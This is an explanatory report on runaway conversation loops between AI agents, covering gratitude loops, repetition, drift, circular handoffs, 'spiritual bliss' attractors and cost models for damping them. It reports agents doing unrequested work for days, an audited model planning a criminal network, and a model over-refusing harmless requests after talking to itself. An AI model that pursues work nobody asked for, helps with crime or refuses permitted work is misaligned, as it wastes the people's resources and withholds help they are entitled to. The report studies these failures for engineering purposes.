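# Runaway conversation loops among language model agents and how to damp them

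## What a runaway conversation between agents is

A runaway loop is an exchange between AI agents that continues or intensifies through the agents' own replies after it has stopped being useful to the people they work for. For example, a bakery's agent might order forty sacks of flour from a mill's agent. They agree on a price, and the mill's agent confirms the order, which completes the job. But the bakery's agent answers every message, so it thanks the mill for the fast service. The mill's agent replies that it was a pleasure, and the two go on exchanging compliments. By the sixtieth message, each is calling the other the finest partner in the trade, and both businesses are paying for messages that have nothing to do with an order.

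### The parts of the exchange

An agent is a language model run in a program that lets it take repeated steps, use tools and send messages. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Agents of Chaos*, their report on a two-week trial of live agents with email accounts and chat access. They warn that when they write that an agent "believed" or "refused" something, they mean only its observable behaviour. The same applies to the thanks in the flour order. The agents produce the sort of text that grateful people write, and an observer can see that the bill is growing without deciding whether the agents feel gratitude.

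A turn is one agent's complete response to what it has received, including any tool use before it replies. For example, the mill's agent takes one turn to look up the stock, work out a price and write its quote. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) count turns this way in *Echoing*, their study of customer agents bargaining with seller agents, and allow up to ten model calls per turn.

Before the conversation starts, each business writes its agent a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives every time the program calls it. In the *Echoing* experiments, the system prompt contained the agent's identity, the date, its instructions and an account of what different outcomes were worth, which the agent was not to reveal. The system prompt and the conversation so far must both fit in the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once.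 Developers measure that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually pay by the token. Problems can start well before the window is full, and *Building multi-agent systems*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that the quality of responses can fall as the context grows.

A termination condition is the test that decides whether an exchange is over. Shekkizhar and colleagues stopped a conversation when the two sides completed a transaction or when each agent had taken about a dozen turns, and either agent could end it at any point by calling a tool. The bakery and the mill have none of these conditions, and their rule for answering messages doesn't say when to leave one unanswered.

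### The feedback path

The mill agent's output becomes the bakery agent's input. The bakery agent's output becomes the mill agent's next input, and each agent adds both messages to its own copy of the history, so both histories grow with every turn. In notation adapted from Shekkizhar and colleagues, the message at turn t is

m(t) = π( s(t), m(t−1) )

where m(t−1) is the partner's last message, s(t) is everything the agent holds privately (its instructions, its copy of the history, the results of its tools) and π is the language model. After the opening request, fresh information from outside can enter only through the tool results. Once the flour order stands, neither agent has anything left to look up. From then on each reply depends on earlier replies, fixed instructions and some randomness in the wording.

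The two businesses may well be renting the same model without knowing it. Researchers call a conversation between copies of one model self-play, and a conversation between different models mixed-play. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates of both kinds and found that some models pull their partners toward their own style, while others easily shift toward their partner's.

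*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) describes a minimal feedback loop between two models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B. Neither had a system prompt, and each read only the other's latest reply, passed through a plain text file. The researchers started 50 conversations from different opening sentences and let each run for 50 replies of at most 50 tokens. In 35 of them, the models began repeating the same or similar text, and the repetition tended to last to the end. Some of the other 15 wandered off the subject, in a few cases suddenly, into lists or snippets of computer code.

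That count is a poor guide to how often today's agents will loop, because both models are small, old base models, trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation. The experiment does show that the path alone can cause a loop. These models had no instruction to be polite and no task to finish, and repetition still took over in most runs.

### Five failures

The simplest failure is an exchange that does not end. *Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which a researcher told Ash and Flux, two agents that the researcher did not own, to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other was to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. A follow-up question in every message makes the next reply nearly certain, so the agents effectively had no stopping point. An exchange can also run on because the agents miss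 a valid termination condition. MAST, a checklist researchers use to label failures in multi-agent systems, includes this failure, which *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes as failing to recognise that the stopping criteria are met.

Repetition means returning to the same content, in the same words or new ones. The MAST entry for it covers needlessly redoing completed steps "without new context". The last condition matters because redoing a step after learning something is often sensible. Conversations can also repeat a theme or style. An attractor is a theme or style that conversations reach from many different starting points and then tend to stay in.

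Mutual flattery means agents praising, thanking or agreeing with each other more than the content warrants. An interviewee in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* describes reading a batch of open-ended conversations between copies of Claude and finding that basically all of them passed through "spirals of gratitude". Excessive thanks are harmless, but flattery does harm when one agent approves another's bad plan because approval is the agreeable thing to write.

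Drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned role, task or standard. In one kind of drift, which Shekkizhar and colleagues call echoing, an agent takes on the role of its conversation partner, as the bakery's agent would if it began recommending the mill's premium flour to its own employer. Drift is hard to spot from results alone. About 93 percent of the conversations they studied ended in a completed deal, including some in which the customer agent had begun to talk like the seller.

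In escalation, each side's move prompts a stronger move from the other. Suppose the flour arrives late. The bakery's agent withholds a tenth of the payment, the mill's agent adds a penalty fee, the bakery's agent cancels the standing order, and the mill's agent passes the account to debt collectors. Unlike the flour agents' endless courtesies, an escalating exchange can do its damage in a few turns, four in this case, and more through actions than through words.

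A single conversation can show several of these failures. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an agent named Claudius under a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Staff sometimes came in to find that the two had been chatting all night. In the published excerpt, Cash hails an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes of business, and Claudius replies with an ultimate final confirmation that quotes Cash's praise at length. The exchange shows every failure except escalation: the agents keep talking after announcing that they have finished, repeat themselves, praise each other heavily, and drift from selling snacks to "eternal transcendence".

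This excerpt is a single example, and Anthropic doesn't say how many such nights there were. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that failures overlap. The researchers collected 3,211 debates in which groups of agents discussed a question for more than one round and still got it wrong, and they labelled each debate with every type of failure the evidence supported. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9 percent of the debates, and failures to reach agreement or a decision appeared in 83.4 percent. Because these figures add up to more than 100 percent, at least 78 percent of the debates must have had both. The debates were about test questions and weren't at risk of running all night, but the overlap suggests that fixing a single fault may not be enough to fix a bad conversation.

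### Long work, deadlock and livelock

Many systems make agents repeat steps on purpose, so a long conversation is not necessarily a runaway loop. Strands Agents' *Graph with Loops*, a tutorial for one agent-building toolkit, sets up a cycle in which agents write a text, review it and improve it until it meets a quality standard. Anthropic's guide has one agent write code and a second test it. If the tests fail, the first agent tries again with the list of faults added to its instructions, and after three failed attempts the program stops and reports an error.

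Repetition does not prove that a conversation has run away either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents carrying out investigations and found repeated steps in 71 percent of the successful runs of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and in 59 percent of its failed runs. Repeating steps seems to be part of how these agents search.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering costly actions, or keeps adding to the agent's stored text, with no effective limit. In one example, a project called bisheng, the code calls a model, adds the model's request for a web search to the message history, and calls the model again with the longer history. The loop ends only when the model stops asking for searches. Hou and colleagues wrote a program to find this pattern in source code, ran it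 on 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 cases in 47 of them.

Their definition suits a program that reads code, and they deliberately leave out exchanges that can be recognized as fruitless only from their meaning, such as the flour agents' thanks. To call those thanks a runaway loop, someone has to know what the bakery wanted, which is why this report's definition refers to the people the agents work for. This can be hard to judge. During their nine days, Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which looks much like work, though their owner had never asked for it.

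Deadlock is an older computer science term for programs that are stuck waiting for each other. The mill's agent might hold the order until it has a delivery address, while the bakery's agent holds back the address until it has a confirmed order. A deadlock produces no messages, so it uses no tokens and never reaches a limit on the number of turns. Detecting it requires a time limit.

In a livelock, both parties stay active and keep reacting to each other, but neither makes progress. tianpan.co's *The Agentic Deadlock* (2026), an engineering blog post, gives the example of agents that endlessly insist that the other go first. A livelock that messages keep going is also a runaway loop. Agents can also livelock without exchanging messages, for example by repeatedly overwriting each other's entries in a shared calendar. The flour agents are in a runaway loop but not a livelock, because their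 task succeeded long ago.

### What a person would have supplied

If the baker were typing instead of the bakery's agent, the exchange would end at about the second thank-you, because the baker would get bored and have other work to do. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that the later stage of training, which turns a language model into an assistant, is geared toward use by people, but a conversation between two agents has no person in it.

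Leaving a conversation is the easiest part to measure. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) note in *Flipping the Dialogue* that people usually end a conversation with an AI assistant by disengaging without feedback. They told four assistant models to play the human user and to output an end marker once the user had what they came for. They then scored the models' endings out of 100 against the points where real users had stopped, penalising both stopping too early and carrying on too long. The four models scored between 1.4 and 15.3, with GPT-4o, reputedly the largest, scoring lowest. A small model that the researchers trained on real users' messages scored 63.5.

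All four assistants date from 2024, and newer ones may well stop more readily. But a small model with different training did far better, and the gap between 15 and 63 suggests that training a model to be an assistant causes the problem.

Conversations between agents also lack the correction a human would provide. In the same study, assistants playing the user began answering the question themselves in roughly 20 to 60 percent of test conversations, and they accepted offers to change the subject more often than models trained on users' messages did. A human customer would say something if a hotel clerk started talking like a guest. In an example from Shekkizhar and colleagues, a customer agent started talking like the hotel and proposed a package, and the hotel's agent accepted it without comment.

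People are not especially good at ending conversations. *Pandora's Box* (2021) reports Harvard research on 932 conversations, which almost never ended when both people wanted. But they did end, and people have routines for ending them. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* lists thanks, good wishes, goodbyes and phrases like "see you soon" among the features its researchers looked for in closings. The flour agents produce all of these, but each one arrives as a new message to answer. Ash had the same problem with people. Under pressure from an angry researcher, it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied again each time someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that it had no way to mute anyone, so even perfect judgment about when to stop would not have been enough.

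### Damping

Friction damps a pendulum by making each swing smaller than the one before. For agents, damping is any rule or device that makes each round of an exchange less likely, smaller or less intense than the last, or that stops the exchange outright. There are four kinds: hard limits on turns, tokens and who may reply; decay rules, which slow an exchange the longer it runs, and checks on whether it is still making progress; ways for agents to stop, stay silent or keep to their role; and supervisors, which are programs, models or people outside the exchange that can redirect or end it.

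## Why exchanges fail to end, and what they cost

A conversation between two agents lasts as long as both keep replying, and most agents reply by default. Developers train chat models on examples in which every message from a user gets an answer, so the models answer even a thank-you. A model also writes something every time a program calls it, and that text goes out as a message unless the developer has provided a tool for leaving the conversation or a code word for silence.

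A program that runs agents usually sends each reply without asking a person. In AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for building teams of agents, developers can set an agent never to ask for human input, and it then answers incoming messages automatically. Microsoft's tutorial *Terminating Conversations Between Agents* demonstrates this with two comedians, Cathy and Joe. Joe asks for a joke, Cathy tells one, Joe laughs and tells another, and Cathy does the same. The program then stops them because the tutorial limits each agent to two turns. With a limit of three, each tells one more joke. Their instructions give each agent a name and a place in a comedy duo but include no rule for when to stop.

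### Thanks and goodbyes

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) described one of the first systems in which two chat models work through a task without a person. Both were copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. One played a user who gives instructions, such as a stock trader, and the other played an assistant who carries them out, such as a Python programmer. In some of the 25,000 conversations the researchers generated, the two agents fell into an endless loop of thanking each other or saying goodbye.

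The researchers add that the agents were sometimes aware of the loop and still couldn't break out of it. When an agent remarks that it is stuck, the program delivers the remark like any other message, so the exchange can continue.

CAMEL's instructions probably contributed. The assistant had to end every solution with "Next request", which the researchers included to keep the conversation moving. This helps during a task but not at the end. To close the conversation, they told the user agent to reply with only a special marker once the task was complete, and the program stopped when the marker appeared. They warn that without it, the agents might keep saying "thank you" or "goodbye" indefinitely.

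AutoGen's users had the same problem. AG2's *Install the correct package*, an FAQ page, describes a "gratitude loop" in which agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo finish a task, then continuously congratulate and thank each other. The page attributes the loop to the model and says that GPT-4 has no trouble retaining its instructions. For those who want to keep using the cheaper model, it suggests adding a notice to the opening request. The notice forbids expressing appreciation and tells the agents to say TERMINATE if "thank you" or "you're welcome" comes up. AG2 puts the success rate at around 90 percent but doesn't describe a test, so the figure is best read as the developers' impression.

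GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, and current models are much better at following an instruction to stop, but complaints about loops have continued. *Architecture Proposal*, a post on AutoGen's issue page, calls the "Infinite Agreement Loop" the most infamous problem in the field. The post is poor evidence that such loops are still common, because it comes from an engineering firm offering to build a fix and contains no logs or counts. But it reasonably attributes the problem to the toolkit's reliance on the model to detect when a conversation is over.

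### Stop tests that miss the end

Many programs decide when to end a conversation by searching for a particular word. Microsoft's tutorial uses TERMINATE as its first example, and an agent ends the chat if the message it has just received contains that word. "Thanks again, and good luck with the baking!" would end a conversation between two people, but here the chat would continue. Another of the tutorial's examples searches for "good bye" as two words, so a comedian agent that signed off with "Goodbye!" would not end the chat either.

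Which agent runs the test also matters. AG2's *ending a chat* tells developers to put it on the agent that receives the closing message, because an agent checks incoming messages before it replies. Suppose the mill's agent has instructions to finish with DONE, and the developer puts the test on that same agent. The test then examines only the bakery's messages, which may never contain the word.

Keyword tests can also end a chat too early, since they match any message that mentions the word. In the tutorial, Joe opens by asking Cathy to tell a joke and then say the words GOOD BYE. The test checks the messages Joe receives, so the chat ends after Cathy's joke, as planned. If it checked the messages Cathy receives, Joe's request would end the chat before she told the joke.

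In *My Agent is not stopping even i use TERMINATE*, a developer, sunilsvsnlr, asked why a team of an assistant and a code executor kept going after the code had run successfully. The reply was that each application probably needs its own kind of termination setting. That is sound advice, but it means every developer has to decide anew what counts as finished.

Alongside its marker, CAMEL had a more forgiving test that ended a conversation if the user agent went three rounds without giving an instruction. This can catch a thanks loop without recognising thanks, because in CAMEL every useful message carries the label "Instruction:" or "Solution:", and pleasantries usually carry neither. *Under the Surface* (2024) sorted messages from conversations of this type by the same labels and described those with neither as often being apologies or unhelpful praise. The test depends on a fixed format,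 so it would not work for a bakery and a mill that write to each other in ordinary prose without labels.

### Circular handoffs

Even without courtesies, an exchange can run on when each agent passes the job to another. Suppose the mill has a sales agent and a delivery agent. The bakery's agent asks for a discount because the flour came late. The sales agent's instructions are to pass anything about deliveries to the delivery agent, whose instructions are to pass anything about prices to the sales agent. Both agents follow their instructions, so the request goes back and forth until something outside the exchange stops it.

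*The Perils of Infinite Loops in a Multi-Agent System*, a thread in the user community of another toolkit, LlamaIndex, describes a user's demonstration with one agent for adding and another for multiplying. When asked to "Multiply the last answer by 2", the system got stuck in an endless cycle of transferring to an agent that asked for a transfer. Nobody in the thread established why, but the job may have needed something from both agents, the earlier sum and the multiplication tool. A single report about a toy system can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that agents can get stuck even without an open-ended subject. A better stop word would not have helped, because no agent had finished anything.

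### How often agents miss the end

Anecdotes like these don't show how much of the trouble in agent teams comes from failing to stop. The best count is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which produced the MAST checklist. Six experts began by reading about 150 traces, so that the failure categories would come from the records rather than the researchers' expectations. A trace is the full log of one run, and these averaged more than 15,000 lines. The runs came from five agent frameworks working on programming and mathematics, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them.

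Three annotators then tested the resulting definitions. Each labelled the same five traces alone, then they discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and repeated the process with new traces. After three rounds, their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then had o1, an OpenAI model, label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. When they compared its labels with those of the human experts, o1 had found 77 percent of the failures the experts marked, and 83 percent of the failures it reported were ones the experts had also marked.

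Repeating completed steps was the most common of the 14 failure types, at 15.7 percent. Missing the termination condition came third, at 12.4 percent, about twice the 6.2 percent for stopping too early. The 14 figures add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures found, not shares of runs, and the 12.4 percent does not mean that one run in eight fails to stop.

The count may also miss some loops. Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run that doesn't achieve its task, and the flour agents completed theirs before the compliments began. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy of communication failures similarly doesn't capture every problem in runs that reach the right answer.

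AG2 attributes its gratitude loops to the model, but Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough and that many failures come from system design. Their comparisons support both views. In the MetaGPT framework, GPT-4o had 39 percent fewer system design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This category includes repeated steps and missed endings. With GPT-4o in both frameworks, MetaGPT had at least 60 percent fewer of these failures than ChatDev, although it had more failures in checking its work. The framework made the bigger difference here, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are fairly close in ability, and a much stronger model could well matter more.

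Their study also shows that deciding which agent can end a conversation needs as much thought as deciding the conditions for ending it. In ChatDev, which simulates a software company, one agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. Giving the chief executive agent the final say contributed to a 9.4 percent rise in the success rate.

All the models in that count are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on the leading models of 2026. The closest study is *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, which applied the same checklist to three newer models carrying out investigations. Repeated steps were the most common failure for all three, with 86 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. The problem has therefore persisted, though its size varies considerably by model. The paper also gives overall shares of 15.7 percent for repetition and 12.4 percent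 for missed endings, but these match Cemri and colleagues' figures to the decimal and shouldn't count as a second measurement. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) also uses the checklist, on the small open models GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but its results come from a single run.

Failure counts that rely on a model's labels deserve some distrust. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, had three additional models explain the same failures using the same definitions, and they disagreed. Those models saw only the team's final response and the correct answer, whereas Cemri and colleagues' labeller had the whole trace and worked examples. The shares of failures that Cemri and colleagues report for each type are probably good enough to show that failing to stop is a common problem. They can't support fine comparisons between types, particularly since Cemri and colleagues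 themselves warn that an automatic labeller may confuse failures with similar symptoms.

### How long two agents keep talking

A simple model shows why rare failures to stop can matter so much. Suppose that each message ends the exchange with probability p, either because the other agent stays silent or because a stop test fires. The exchange contains the first message and, with probability 1 − p, a continuation that is just like a new exchange. If L is the average number of messages, then

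L = 1 + (1 − p)L, which gives L = 1/p

With p = 0.05, the average exchange has 20 messages, and half of all exchanges end by the fourteenth. The chance of an exchange going past N messages is (1 − p)^N, which is about 0.6 percent for 100 messages. A business whose agents hold 10,000 such exchanges a day would have about 60 of them run past 100 messages.

The share of long exchanges is very sensitive to p. Halving p to 0.025 only doubles the average length, to 40 messages, but it raises the share of exchanges that pass 100 messages from 0.6 percent to 8 percent, about a thirteenfold increase.

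There are reasons to think that p falls as a conversation goes on. A language model continues the text it is given, so sixty polite replies in the history serve as sixty examples of answering politely. The developer's instruction to stop, written once at the beginning, makes up a shrinking share of what the model reads. This account fits AG2's description of its termination notice as a "little nudge" to help the model remember, and also the experiment with Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, where repetition tended to last to the end once it had begun. None of this measures p directly, and p might rise in a capable model that recognises the exchange has become pointless and has some way to leave.

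Even a slow fall in p, the chance of stopping, can keep some exchanges from ever ending. Suppose p starts at 0.05 and each message lowers it by a twentieth of its current value. About 36 percent of exchanges then never end, because p shrinks toward zero too quickly, whereas every exchange would eventually end if p stayed at 0.05.

The model also leaves out differences between exchanges. Suppose AG2's notice works in 90 percent of exchanges, which end after 10 messages, while the other 10 percent run until a limit stops them at 1,000. The average is then 109 messages, although no exchange is close to that length, and the failed 10 percent produce more than 90 percent of the traffic.

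### How groups take off

In a group, one message can provoke several replies. Suppose there are n agents, all of which see every message, and each agent other than the sender answers with probability q. The reply rate R, the average number of new messages that one message provokes, is

R = (n − 1)q

An opening message brings R replies on average, those replies bring R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the total including the opening message is

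1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The two-agent model is the smallest case. With n = 2 and q = 0.95, R is 0.95 and the average is again 20 messages.

If five agents each answer one message in five, R is 0.8, and an opening message leads to an exchange of 5 messages on average. If a sixth agent joins, R is exactly 1. Every exchange still dies out eventually, but the average length is infinite. With seven agents, R is 1.2 even though each agent still answers only one message in five, and the exchange can grow without limit. Each round is on average a fifth larger than the one before, so the twentieth round of replies averages about 38 messages.

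Such a group can pass a test and still be dangerous. Even with R = 1.2, about 63 percent of exchanges die out, usually because the first few messages get few replies or none. A developer who tries the group three times therefore has about a one in four chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The model assumes that q is the same for every agent and message, but real agents are more likely to answer a question than a remark, and reply rates may fall as a thread gets deeper. It also assumes that agents decide independently whether to reply, but one answer can make another unnecessary or start a round of agreement. Finally, it assumes that each message gets its own replies, but an agent that checks its inbox once an hour might answer ten messages with one.

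Many programs also control who speaks. The team in sunilsvsnlr's question used a round-robin chat, in which the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each message then gets at most one reply, so R can't rise above 1 and the exchange behaves like the two-agent case, however many agents are on the team. It can still go on forever, but the messages can't multiply. The group model is a better fit for open channels, where any agent may respond to any message.

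### What a long exchange costs

Each time an agent takes a turn, its program normally sends the model the whole conversation so far. If every turn adds m tokens, there is no history to read on the first turn, m tokens on the second, 2m on the third and (T − 1)m on turn T. Over T turns that adds up to

tokens read = m × T(T − 1)/2

For 100 turns of 300 tokens each, the agents read 1,485,000 tokens to write 30,000. Doubling the exchange to 200 turns roughly quadruples the reading, to 5,970,000 tokens. The formula leaves out the system prompt, which the model also rereads every turn. A 2,000-token prompt would add 200,000 tokens over the first 100 turns.

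Li and colleagues gave this quadratic growth as their reason for stopping CAMEL conversations at 40 messages. At 300 tokens per message, the agents read 234,000 tokens over 40 messages, less than a sixth of what they would read over 100.

Because of this growth, the average bill is also larger than the bill for an exchange of average length. With p = 0.05, the average exchange has 20 messages, and agents read 57,000 tokens in an exchange of that length. But the average amount of reading across all exchanges is m(1 − p)/p², or 114,000 tokens, which is twice as much. A few long exchanges account for the difference, so a developer who budgets from the average length will underestimate the bill.

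The *Architecture Proposal* post warns of a $500 overnight bill from two agents endlessly complimenting each other. The bill is hypothetical but not absurd. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a hundred turns cost about $5, which few businesses would notice, but about 1,050 turns cost $500. Two agents sending a message every 30 seconds would reach 1,050 turns in just under nine hours, if their context windows could hold 315,000 tokens. Slower or terser exchanges cost far less, and the nine days of messages between Ash and Flux used only about 60,000 tokens.

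*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which leading models working on their own could not predict when they would use up a token budget, so agents may not foresee the cost of a runaway exchange. It also cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in deployed systems, including runaway loops, overspent token budgets and unlimited retries. The catalogue can confirm that such failures happen outside the laboratory, but nobody can calculate their rate without knowing how many systems ran normally.

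In a group, an agent's decision not to answer also costs money, because the agent has to read the message first, and that normally takes a call to the model. In the group of five, where each agent answers one message in five, four out of five readings produce no message.

Caching makes rereading cheaper. The provider stores its processed version of recently read text and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. If the discount were 90 percent, the 100 turns would cost about as much as reading 200,000 tokens at full price, instead of 1,485,000. The total cost still grows with the square of the conversation's length, and the saving disappears if the agents reply so slowly that the stored version expires. Caching also lets a loop run longer before it reaches a spending limit. At the prices above, a $5 limit would stop the uncached exchange after about 100 turns and the cached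 one after about 270.

If the program summarises older messages so that the history never exceeds 3,000 tokens, total reading grows linearly with the number of turns instead of quadratically. The 100 turns then require reading about 280,000 tokens, plus the tokens used to write the summaries, and each further turn adds another 3,000. A loop of 1,000 turns would require reading about 3 million tokens instead of 150 million.

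A summary may also affect whether the exchange ends, but it's hard to say in which direction. It removes the long run of polite replies, which could make another one less likely. But it might also omit the thirty goodbyes that would have shown either agent that it was in a loop, or the fact that the flour order has gone through. Without that confirmation, the bakery's agent might order another forty sacks, which would cost more than another thank-you. MAST includes a failure type for lost history, in which an agent goes back to an earlier state of the conversation, and it made up 2.8 percent of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted.

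## Conversations that settle into repetition and fixed themes

Two agents that keep talking usually run out of new things to write long before they use up their budget. The flour agents keep repeating their compliments, and other pairs repeat a phrase, return to one theme or trade single emoji. These end states are called attractors, a term from the mathematics of systems that change step by step.

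The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble, which rolls there from any point on the side, stays there, and rolls back after a small push. In a conversation, the push might be a single message about something else. Whether the old theme then returns matters most for damping, because it determines whether an interruption ends the repetition or only delays it.

A simple model shows how a mild habit could produce all of this. Give each message a score x for warmth, and suppose that the reply scores

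x(t+1) = b + k·x(t)

where b is the warmth a model adds by habit and k is the share of the last message's warmth that carries over. If k is between 0 and 1, the scores settle at b/(1 − k). With b = 1 and k = 0.9 they settle at 10, ten times the habit itself. A conversation that starts at 0 reaches 6.5 after ten messages and 9.6 after thirty, and one that starts at 20 cools to 10. If an outsider makes one message 4 points cooler, about half the effect has gone seven messages later. If k is 1 or more, there is no settled level, and warmth grows until something else limits it.

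### Claude Opus 4

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports on tests done before their release. Researchers connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them no task, only prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic terms. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or messages containing only blank space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

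In one transcript the copies exchange a "Namaste", then one sends the word "Silence" in brackets and the other answers "Perfect stillness". Even the "Silence" message drew a reply, as the flour agents' thanks did.

Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5 percent of them and "love" in 95 percent, each more than 50 times on average. These counts are good evidence of a shared theme because the words appeared in nearly every conversation. Some of the emoji counts are much weaker evidence. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but 13.6 of those 15 came from a single conversation that contained 2,725 spirals, and more than four in five conversations had none.

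Inviting two AI models to do anything, with nobody else present, comes close to suggesting AI as the subject. The automated audits in the same card are a harder test because they gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. It still reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions. In one audit designed to draw out dangerous behaviour, Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing, and ended up writing a Sanskrit title of the Buddha and single characters for "one" and "emptiness".

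So a task seems to reduce this tendency a great deal without eliminating it. How much it helps is hard to say because the 90 to 100 percent figure counts talk of consciousness, while the 13 percent figure counts the full bliss state. The conversation partners also differed, since the audits used an auditor with its own agenda instead of a second copy of the model.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic ran the experiment on a wider range of models for the system card of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with a copy of itself, prompted with variations of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The main theme changed sharply from one generation to the next. Consciousness was the main theme in 72 percent of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 percent of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were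 mainly about the conversation itself, 46 percent of Opus 4.6's were mainly about whether the exchange was a performance, and half of Mythos Preview's were mainly about uncertainty, typically about its own experience.

These percentages depend on how one counts. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on the card, lists consciousness as the dominant topic in only about 35 percent of Opus 4's conversations, an estimate read from a bar chart. The word appeared in all 200 of Opus 4's earlier conversations, but a conversation can mention consciousness throughout and still be mostly about something else.

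Newer models also ended their conversations differently. Bliss, which Anthropic identified here by long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, ended 32 percent of Opus 4.1's conversations but none by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Emoji use fell from 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5. The newer models still settled into repetition, however. Sonnet 4.6 dwindled to exchanges of single emoji in 66 percent of its conversations and Opus 4.6 in 57 percent. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55 percent of its conversations ended in circular discussion of the conversation's failure to end.

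In one published transcript, two copies of Mythos Preview discuss their uncertainty, write a sonnet together and begin to say goodbye. One promises not to reply if the other sends another symbol. The other thanks it and makes the same promise. The next message is a turtle emoji, and the goodbyes continue. Some conversations in the set began with a small task the copies invented for themselves, but this structure faded within a few turns.

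Anthropic's changes between generations, whatever they were, replaced one end state with others, so a developer who checked only for cosmic language would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. There is less information about the newest Claude models. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no section on self-interaction, and neither does its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September.

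### Models from other developers

Models other than Claude also drift into spiritual themes. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had copies of each of seven models talk to each other for 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and an open-ended prompt, with five conversations per model in the main comparison. Another model sorted stretches of each conversation into six phases, the last two being spiritual or meditative convergence and compression into symbols. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached these last two phases before the conversation was half over and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

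The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding of no bliss in the 4.5 generation. The most likely reason is that Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted any meditative or symbolic ending, so a quiet exchange of single emoji could qualify without capitals or infinity signs. They also used Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, so an independent check of that model's conversations would be useful.

They conclude that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than a particular model or prompt. This goes further than their evidence, because three of the seven models mostly stayed out of the state and all the conversations compared used the same kind of open invitation.

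They also tested how a settled conversation affects an agent's later behaviour by placing the finished conversation in the model's context and then sending the model 300 harmful requests. Every model with room to improve gave more safe responses than it had without the conversation, and the gains were larger after bliss conversations. But the bliss conversations came mostly from different models than the others did, and for DeepSeek a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed, so the spiritual content may have contributed little. Grok 4.3 also refused about six times as many harmless requests after talking to itself, which would be a problem for an agent that had to return to work.

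### Debates between the same and different models

Ko and Geiping gave models 20 controversial social policy questions to debate, rather than an open invitation to choose their own subject. In each debate, one agent supported a statement and the other opposed it, and both received prepared arguments. Seven models debated copies of themselves (self-play) and other models (mixed-play). An eighth, Claude 4.5 Opus, took part only in shorter self-play debates.

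To compare each model's final messages, Ko and Geiping used a program that turns each message into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for messages of similar meaning. They subtracted the average list for each topic so the remainder would reflect a model's manner more than the subject of the debate. In a two-dimensional plot, the self-play debates began close together and moved apart, each model toward its own region. When they repeated some of the debates with new random seeds, or gave both agents a neutral role, the debates ended in similar regions.

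Their main numerical score is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final messages and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the first model's own messages. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign of separate regions, and every model passes, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08. But the average squared distance between two clouds of points always equals the spread of each cloud plus the squared distance d² between their centres. For models A and B, with spreads W(A) and W(B), this gives

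score = 1 + W(B)/W(A) + d²/W(A)

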